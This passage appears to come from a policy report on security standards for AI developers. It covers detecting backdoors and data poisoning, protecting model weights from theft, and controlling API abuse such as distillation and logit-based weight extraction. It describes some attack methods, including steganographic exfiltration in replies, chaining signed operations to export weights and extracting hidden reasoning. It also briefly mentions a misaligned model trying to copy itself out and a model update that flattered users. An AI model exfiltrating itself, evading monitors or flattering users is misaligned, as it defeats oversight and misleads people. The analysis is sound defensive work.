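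The scanner BAIT looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It gives the model each possible first token of that response and checks whether the same text follows regardless of the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces false alarms and misses on models that write code, because code has so much fixed structure. Searching for a trigger also cannot detect poison that has none, such as poison that makes the model write insecure code all the time.

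The tests are often small and artificial. One set of trials in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) used ten poisoned and ten clean examples of each type of model, with random sentences as triggers. A real attacker has no reason to choose a trigger like those in the tests.

Other detectors check each prompt while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets its detector to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of clean prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them, so it could hardly block every flagged prompt.

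For now, a standard could require a developer to scan its model for backdoors and report which ones the scanner can detect, how many clean models the scanner's makers tested it on, and how many of those it flagged. An assessor could also give the developer a mix of clean and deliberately poisoned models to scan, without saying which is which. Requiring the developer's own model to pass the scan would mean little, because a clean result rules out only the backdoors the scanner can detect.

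### Removing the poison and retraining

Suppose a developer takes 250 documents from a website and later learns that an attacker controlled the site. With good provenance records, the developer can find the documents and the models trained on them, but must then decide what to do about those models.

Further training on clean data might weaken the backdoor, but a developer can't assume that a few more weeks of it will remove the backdoor. In the experiment with the German trigger, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In the agent experiments, the backdoor survived a full round of fine-tuning on clean data.

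Returning to an earlier checkpoint is more reliable, but it may save very little training. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pre-training, the first will appear on average about 0.4 per cent of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run to avoid them all. The developer could instead return to a point about 40 per cent of the way through, when the model had seen only about 100 of the documents, since 100 were too few in the gibberish experiment. But that threshold may not apply to other backdoors. Checkpoints are much more useful if the poison was in the fine-tuning data, because the developer can keep the pre-trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

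A standard could require developers to keep the data, code and checkpoints needed for retraining, and to rehearse retraining on a small model. The assessor would plant a harmless backdoor in data from a named source, ask the developer to remove that source and retrain, and then check whether the trigger still works. This would test the records and the retraining procedure together at modest cost.

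Retraining a large commercial model would be far more expensive, and a developer that had found nothing more than suspicious documents would have a strong incentive to decide that they were harmless. The standard could reduce this incentive by setting out in advance when a developer must act. For example, it might require a developer to withdraw or retrain a model once someone had demonstrated a trigger that made it run an attacker's commands.

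## Protecting model weights against theft

A developer that finds poison in its training data can withdraw the model and train another, but withdrawing a model doesn't disable a stolen copy of its weights. The thief can run that copy for years without the safeguards, and the developer can't cut off access or monitor how it is used.

A stolen copy is easy to hide, since a one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive. The developer usually has several copies, on the servers that train and run the model and in backups. Encrypting the backups helps only while the key stays secret. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

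According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a developer. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists many of them, including guessing passwords, bribing employees, getting a spy hired and breaking in with weapons. A standard that covered only computer networks would leave most of the human and physical routes open.

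### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND's security levels provide the scale that ETSI's "proportionate protections" lack. Each level describes the attacker that the protection should stop:

| Level | Attacks to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
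| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

According to Rinberg and colleagues' summary of the scale, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks listed for its level. A system at SL5, the highest level, could only "plausibly" do so.

A level defined by its attacker doesn't go out of date when somebody invents a new way to break in. But it has the same weakness as ETSI's "withstand", because an assessor can't observe whether a company would stop an intelligence agency. They can only judge whether the company's safeguards would be enough.

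Few companies have promised much on this scale. Signatories of the EU's code of practice largely write their own security frameworks, so a reader has to read each company's document to learn which attackers it covers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary.

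Nevo compared two of these policies with the RAND levels. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies rewrite these policies fairly often, so the comparison needs repeating with each new version.

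### The attacker in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft is an attempt to turn the top level into specific controls. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using a state's infrastructure and the access to other systems that the state has built up over decades.

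The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a developer would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption explains the draft's most drastic requirement, that the whole SL5 network be air-gapped (not connected to any outside network). A company couldn't run a public chatbot from that network. To sell access to a protected model, it would have to put a copy on servers that customers can reach, and that copy would no longer have SL5 protection.

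The protected assets also include research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, because a state might prefer to damage a competitor's model rather than copy it. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider. Version 0.1 has no controls specific to that case, although Thiergart and colleagues expect most defences against spies to help.

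### Enclaves, people and chips

The air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a protected model can write and try out code in the wider SL5 network, where the draft allows unreviewed code to run in confined environments. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside the enclave. To run there, her finished code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed, and the enclave's chips must not run anything unsigned.

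Requiring a signature on each program doesn't fully protect the weights, because an attacker who controls the order of approved operations can combine ones that are harmless alone to steal them. For example, one operation might copy weights into a temporary store and another might export whatever is in that store. Two possible defences suggested in the draft are to have the chip's firmware accept only approved sequences, or to have developers merge the operations into larger programs and check each one as a whole. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips have no mechanism to prevent this attack.

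Two people must also approve important operations on the weights (dual authorisation), and at least one must be a "custodian" from the highest of five staff tiers. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. A spy would then have to recruit or deceive two employees.

The five tiers determine how closely the company checks and monitors each employee. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Staff in the third tier must also report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all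 times.

The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence material. They contain no wireless devices, and their double-door entrances stop one person from following another in. The enclave's computers sit in shielded racks that must reduce electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a nearby attacker could otherwise pick up information from the equipment's emissions.

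The draft also relies on attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about which device and software are running. When an AI chip starts up, it records a measurement of its firmware and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Another machine checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved list before sending the chip any weights, so it doesn't have to trust the computer that contains the chip. This check can detect replaced firmware, but not a flaw in the approved firmware. It would also provide little assurance if an attacker had stolen the manufacturer's keys.

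Today's hardware doesn't fully meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on the separate main processor, and that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Because chip makers must design security features years before production, the draft requires developers to put them into purchase contracts early. A small developer would have little influence over a chip maker's plans, so this probably works only if several large customers make the same demand.

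### How fast a model can leave

Several of these safeguards could fail at once. The draft's last resort is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave per day. It uses the fact that weights are very large compared with most of the results that researchers need. The time an attacker needs is roughly:

days = model size / (compression × usable share of traffic × traffic per day)

If a system holding a 1 TB model sends out 1 TB of data a day, an attacker who can use all of that traffic can steal the model in one day. If the attacker can use only 0.5 per cent of it without detection, the theft takes 200 days, or 20 days if they first compress the weights tenfold.

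Compressing a model's weights tenfold looks realistic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold with little loss after some retraining. They suggest that larger models may compress further.

A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, an attacker who needs 20 days has about an 82 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 200 days has about a 13 per cent chance. A very slow theft may also be worthless, since the model could be obsolete by the time the attacker has all of it.

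The draft requires a limit but leaves each organisation to set the figure for its own models. Under the formula, a developer who wants the theft of a 1 TB model to take at least a year, even with tenfold compression, could let out at most about 274 megabytes of data a day. That is around 3 kilobytes a second, or some 45 million words of plain text a day. This could be enough for a few thousand researchers but might not be for thousands of AI agents that write long reasoning before each answer, so the draft suggests deleting the reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results.

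The limit has to apply to the combined output of all the enclaves that hold the same model. If there are five and each has its own 274-megabyte allowance, an attacker in all five can take a different part of the model from each and have all of it in about ten weeks. The limit also doesn't stop someone from physically removing a disk, or from sending out the 32-byte key to a backup that an accomplice has already copied.

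### Checking that replies are genuine

A company that sells access to its model can't restrict traffic this tightly, because it has to send replies to its customers. Rinberg and colleagues cite RAND's estimate that a provider's data centre often handles hundreds of gigabytes a day, and report that Anthropic already limits outbound traffic. They propose checking whether outgoing text is what the model would have written, mainly to help developers move from SL3 to SL4.

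An attacker who controls the server that runs the model could hide stolen data in ordinary replies to an accomplice with a customer account. For example, the server could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. A filter that checks for gibberish or long strings of numbers would miss this technique, which is called steganography.

The check works because a model's randomness is mostly repeatable. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce almost the same reply. The developer records each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The server processes the prompt and reply in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and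 repeats the random draw at each one. For short texts, this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the reply again.

Small differences remain because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost tied, an honest server may output either. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the same prompt and seed. About 95 per cent of the points in those replies had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. When they ran a version of Meta's Llama on their own equipment, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one.

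The verification server scores each token by how likely an honest server would be to choose it, allowing for rounding. A low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it isn't. An attacker can hide data only where the check would accept more than one token. A choice between two tokens carries one bit (a single 0 or 1), while a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits. The sum over all tokens is an upper limit on how much data the attacker can hide, whatever encoding they use.

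Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the usable share of traffic to below 0.5 per cent, the figure used in the 200-day example. The example gives daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its starting point of about one day is correct only if the unit is gigabytes. The check became slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. They did not test speculative decoding, which is commonly used to speed up replies with a smaller model and may leave an attacker more choices.

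The abstract gives the rate of false alarms as below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is 100 times lower. The results plot the rate in percentages, so the lower figure seems more likely. At 0.01 per cent of tokens, about one in 20 honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm, compared with almost every reply at 1 per cent.

The 200-fold slowdown also assumes an attacker who could otherwise fill every token with stolen data. Such replies would be gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. If a careful attacker could hide one bit per token in text that reads naturally, the check would reduce this to 0.08 bits (half a per cent of 16 bits), a slowdown of only about 12-fold. That is still useful, but 20 days would become about eight months rather than 11 years.

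Checking a random sample of replies takes less work than checking them all. If 1 per cent of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Stronger evidence, such as 100 affected replies, would require a sample of about 12,460 for the same chance.

This protection works only if the logs are complete, the verification server is trustworthy, and the attacker cannot predict which replies the server will sample. The attacker must also have no other way to send the weights out, such as encoding them in the timing of replies. The verification server holds a copy of the weights too, so it needs its own limit on outbound data.

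Rinberg and colleagues let outside attackers choose the seed in their threat model, but in an appendix they assume that no attacker can influence it and warn that the protection weakens sharply otherwise. A standard based on this method should therefore prohibit customers from setting the seed. Compliance would be easy to check by sending a request with a chosen seed and seeing whether the API accepts it.

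### What a test can show about a stronger attacker

Some of these safeguards are straightforward to test. An assessor could check the bandwidth limit by putting a large dummy file in the enclave, trying to send it out as fast as possible and timing the transfer. SP 800-53 calls for exfiltration tests, though it leaves the frequency blank and the SL5 draft doesn't fill it in. The draft also requires developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. These tests check whether the host computer can read protected memory, whether attestation produces valid proofs and whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. An outside assessor could repeat them. Inspectors can also X-ray components and analyse their materials to look for tampering.

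Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, are harder to interpret. If ten independent attempts fail, the chance that another attempt by equally skilled testers would succeed is probably below about 26 per cent. That estimate doesn't apply to a team with better tools. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the techniques of state attackers. He proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials. Such tests would be much more informative, but only a government could arrange them, and agencies may be reluctant to reveal their best methods to a private company.

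The bandwidth test is more useful against a strong attacker because the limit works even if nobody detects the attack. If the hardware lets through only 274 megabytes a day, even someone who controls every program in the enclave can't send more through that connection. The assessor still has to show that the limiter is sound and that there is no other connection, which a strong attacker would be more likely to find. A sensible standard would give more weight to physical limits than to the number of failed break-ins, and would require the developer to state the limit, the size of the model and how long stealing it would take at that rate.

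US government facilities of this kind need official accreditation, but the SL5 draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked areas of AI security by importance. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh, just above tamper-proof hardware modules for weights. The paper discloses that some members of the team work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Still, the SL5 draft seems to support the ranking, since it specifies many safeguards but very little about how an outsider would verify them.

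### Cost, speed and distributed training

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. A developer that paid for them by itself would lose ground to its competitors, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The case for spending this much rests mainly on what attackers could do and would gain. Neither the SL5 draft nor Rinberg and colleagues describe a past theft of a leading model's weights, so there is little evidence for estimating how often one would happen.

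Because SL5 is costly, the draft proposes that developers prepare the slowest parts now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. As a cheaper first step, Nevo suggests building small secure sites that can run a model but not train one. A developer could move the weights there if it discovered after training that theft of the model would be dangerous. However, the weights would have had weaker protection until then, so someone might already have stolen them.

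Research would also become slower. Engineers often find faults by trying one command after another on a running system, and the draft forbids this wherever the weights are. As a compromise, it keeps the enclaves small and allows freer experimentation elsewhere in the network. That should work for people who test ideas on small models, but it helps much less with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations and needs direct access to the weights.

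The draft may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. During training, chips normally combine their results after every batch, and developers increasingly want to spread this work over several data centres. The draft requires each enclave to stay in one building, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier can carry several terabytes, but the chips would have to wait for the delivery. Thiergart and colleagues describe training with one exchange a day as a speculative possibility. They ask whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state, even with two encryption devices from different makers in series, and invite evidence that would let them relax the rule.

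The draft also acknowledges that private companies vetting staff can't search government records as a security agency can, and that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor employees. It says developers may need government help, through classified contracts or new legislation, to screen staff well enough to guard against the attacker it assumes. That would take time, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks developers on the present course will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

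## Controlling access through APIs and accounts

Guarding a model's weights doesn't stop people from misusing the access that a developer sells. A customer with an ordinary account can train a competing model on the original model's replies, work out some of its weights, or get it to repeat parts of its training data. Criminals can also use the model to write thousands of fraudulent messages a day, for example.

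### What a customer can extract

To distil a model, a competitor sends it a large set of tasks, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. The answers are most valuable when they include the reasoning the model wrote before its conclusion. A competitor can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades for reinforcement learning. Distillation is legitimate with permission, and developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

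The competitor ends up with a model that has some of the same abilities but different weights. Anthropic (2026) reports that the original's safeguards don't carry over. It also reports, without giving figures, that distilled models in its own research gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the saved exchanges contained little on those subjects.

An API can also reveal some of a model's weights, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to score every token in a much larger vocabulary. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can calculate the length of the list, which equals the number of linearly independent sets. Further calculation gives the matrix,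 up to a change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) showed that raising one token after another could reveal all the scores. From these, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector its last layer takes as input, and estimated that recovering that layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The last layer is only a small part of a model and can't run on its own.

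Training data can leak too. A model may memorise a passage that appeared many times in its corpus, and a customer who types the opening may get the rest word for word. This is a privacy problem if the passage contains somebody's address.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Its September report accused seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

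| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

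All these figures are Anthropic's own counts. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. The accounts linked to Alibaba all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

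This is plausible evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the logs. Anthropic competes with these companies, and in its February post it uses the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Neither of its published accounts includes a reply from the companies it accuses.

On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Five of the six are on Anthropic's list. The advisory makes it more likely that large-scale distillation happened, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's totals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on the practice.

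The totals are also an uncertain measure of how much was copied. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as output from its Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it first used them to serve customers.

### Rate limits and identity checks

The usual defence against bulk copying is a limit on how many requests an account can make. Suppose that copying an ability takes 10 million exchanges and the limit is 1,000 a day. One account would need more than 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would need only ten days:

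10,000,000 / (1,000 accounts × 1,000 exchanges a day) = 10 days

With 24,000 accounts, the number in the February disclosure, it would take about ten hours. Halving the limit would double these times, but the competitor could cancel that out by opening twice as many accounts, which an honest programmer whose software sends 800 requests a day couldn't do.

The limit in this example would have done little against the campaigns Anthropic describes. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, its accounts averaged at most about 860 exchanges each. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or about six per account per day.

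How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and how soon the developer closes it. The competitor in the example needs 1,000 accounts if each lasts ten days, and 10,000 if each lasts one day. At $5 each, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $50,000, which is trivial for a large company. If a stricter identity check raised the price to $500 each, they would cost $5 million.

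Identity checks have weaknesses. According to Anthropic, resellers open accounts with false names and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Stolen keys are especially hard to detect through identity checks because their real owners may have passed every check. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges. The shell company's registration documents might be in order, so the developer would need to ask who owns it.

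Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail it. This spares most customers from showing a passport, but the check only works if Anthropic has already noticed something suspicious.

An assessor could test an identity check by trying, with the developer's agreement, to open 200 accounts using invented names, prepaid cards and a newly registered company. The assessor would report how many accounts opened, what each cost and how long each stayed open. The assessor should also report how many genuine applicants the check rejected, since a developer could score well by turning away anyone with unusual documents. To test rate limits, the assessor could send requests from many linked accounts at once and see whether the system ever treats them as one customer.

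### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

Developers can make each reply less useful to someone copying the model by withholding token probabilities or the model's full reasoning. In the 2024 attack, recovering the last layer was about ten times cheaper when customers could see probabilities and adjust scores in the same request. Refusing requests that combine the two makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An assessor can send a combined request to check that the API refuses it, then repeat the published attack to see how much it still recovers.

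Withholding probabilities also hinders outsiders with legitimate questions, such as an author who wants to use a membership test to find out whether a model was trained on her book.

Hidden reasoning is harder to protect. Claude's API returns a reference to the reasoning instead of the raw text, so the model can continue its earlier work in the next request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in a new session. Another lab allegedly tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. A safeguard that blocks 99.9 per cent of 12,000 requests would still let about 12 through.

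Anthropic responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation before the reasoning. An assessor could test such measures by placing a random phrase in a test model's hidden reasoning and giving a skilled team a fixed number of attempts to extract it. The phrase makes a leak easy to recognise, whereas the model might have made up a convincing piece of reasoning.

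### Reviewing fine-tuning jobs

Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples while the developer keeps the weights. A customer could fine-tune the model to weaken its safeguards or add a backdoor, then offer the altered model to other people. The developer can screen the examples before training and test the model afterwards.

Screening works best when the examples are obviously harmful. A customer can try to evade it by submitting examples that look harmless separately but teach something harmful together, or by hiding a few bad examples in a large file. Souly and colleagues found that a few bad examples can create a backdoor even in a large dataset.

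An assessor could submit harmless, openly harmful and covertly harmful fine-tuning jobs and record which ones the developer rejects. For each accepted job, the assessor would compare how often the model refuses dangerous requests before and after training. This second measurement matters more because a customer can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards with a harmless dataset.

### Logs and signals from many accounts

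A developer that discovers a campaign needs past conversations to find out how it worked. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate successful attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this requirement has "real costs" with customers.

Someone copying a model through its API can collect responses over a longer period than the provider keeps its logs. If they spread 10 million exchanges evenly over 100 days and 10,000 accounts, each account sends only ten requests a day, and a 30-day log never holds more than 3 million of the exchanges. A longer retention period would help, but it would also expose more customers if someone stole the logs.

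Retention is easy to test. An assessor can send some marked requests, ask the developer to find them on day 29, and check on day 31 that they are gone from the main system and the backups. It is harder to find out whether anyone uses the logs, and ETSI recommends using them but does not require it.

Detecting a distributed campaign usually requires comparing accounts. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can provide further evidence. Anthropic tries to trace the accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together, and it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities.

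Resellers make distillation harder to detect by mixing it with ordinary customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group, the company quickly moved its traffic to another. False alarms are also a problem. Three hundred students working on the same assignment from the same university network might look much like a coordinated campaign.

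A mock copying campaign would be a useful test. With the developer's permission, the assessor opens 500 accounts, sends variations of a harmless set of tasks and counts how many exchanges are completed before the developer links the accounts. Repeating the test with more varied prompts would show how much the result depends on the copier being careless. The developer's staff shouldn't know the dates, or they may watch more closely than usual.

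None of these checks applies to someone who buys the exchanges from a third party. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. This trade is one reason to take seriously the claim in Uren's (2026) title, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. A standard could require authorised resellers to verify their customers and not to sell transcripts, but most of the resellers in Anthropic's report are unauthorised.

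### One model with different levels of access

A developer can also give the public a restricted version of a model and offer a more capable version to customers it has vetted. Both versions may use the same weights.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards "lifted in some areas". Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 allows more cybersecurity and life-science work and is limited to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

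A stricter arrangement gives access only to vetted customers. According to DW, the US government asked OpenAI in June to limit the rollout of its new GPT-5.6 model in this way. Everyone else has to wait, whereas Anthropic's arrangement offers the public the same model as vetted customers, with more safeguards.

Tiered access makes sense because the same skill can help an electricity company find a flaw in its software and help a criminal exploit it. The developer can't always tell from a single request which use is intended, but it may know that the request came from the electricity company. However, the permission belongs to an account, so a criminal who steals an approved customer's key may get the less restricted model while the developer's records list the customer as the user.

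To check the boundary between public and approved access, an assessor could send the same restricted requests from a public account and an approved one, and compare the replies. The assessor should also ask how the developer chose its approved customers and whether someone who leaves an approved company loses access the same day. These checks do not measure how well the public version's safeguards resist jailbreaks.

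### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

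The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised concerns with the White House. Asked about this, Commerce Under Secretary Kessler testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

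On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the version with more, remained unavailable to everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard against the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

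The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

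Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't turn every reply into an export. The government could argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to receiving the technology, but the article finds this unconvincing, by analogy with software. Companies distribute programs in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. Someone can laboriously reconstruct the readable source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exclude the unreadable form.

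A restriction on a group of people can't be more precise than the identity check used to enforce it. A developer could verify customers' nationality in advance, so that a future order restricting access by nationality wouldn't shut out everyone. But these checks would also make it much easier for a government to exclude foreigners, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with security.

### Privacy, researchers and market power

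Identity checks and long retention can leave one company holding both a customer's passport details and their private questions. The forwarded conversations in Anthropic's investigation included names, email addresses, passwords still in use and surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Many of the users did not know that their data had reached Anthropic.

A standard could reduce the risk of identity checks by having a separate company check the documents and send the developer only the result. It could also require full checks only for unusually high usage or access to dangerous capabilities. Neither measure would stop developers from reading conversations, which they may need to do to investigate abuse. A deadline for deleting conversations and a record of every time staff open one would limit this problem.

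Safety testing can look like an attack, so a researcher who sends a model 5,000 dangerous questions to measure how often it refuses them may lose her account. Some people also object to restrictions on the capabilities themselves. One critic of Fable 5's limits, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in June, argued that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

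Protected access is a reasonable answer to at least the first complaint. An independent body could approve a project, and the developer would then have to provide an account with suitable limits and could not close it over embarrassing findings. Attackers will try to exploit this. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes people most often use to open fraudulent accounts, so approval should go to named researchers for a fixed period. The body should also be open to researchers outside the United States and outside well-known universities, since they are most likely to fail an informal test of trustworthiness.

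Market power is a harder problem, because a large developer can decide that a customer is distilling its model and ban them, hindering a competitor, without showing anyone its evidence. Critics can also fairly point out that developers who object to others copying their models trained those models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's February accusations alongside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That settlement weakens the moral case against distillation, though it doesn't make fraudulent accounts acceptable.

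Anthropic's account of Zhipu's copying still supports common rules. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. If that is right, one developer's strict controls mostly send the copier elsewhere, and a shared minimum standard would be more effective. The standard could be made fairer by requiring developers to give banned customers the main reasons and let them appeal to someone outside the company, who could examine the logs in confidence.

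## Requirements for openly released weights

Identity checks, rate limits and bans stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run the model on their own hardware.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a filter that screens requests is a separate program, which a user can leave out. Safeguards trained into the weights take a little more work to remove, usually by fine-tuning. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

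The developer also can't recall a published model. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

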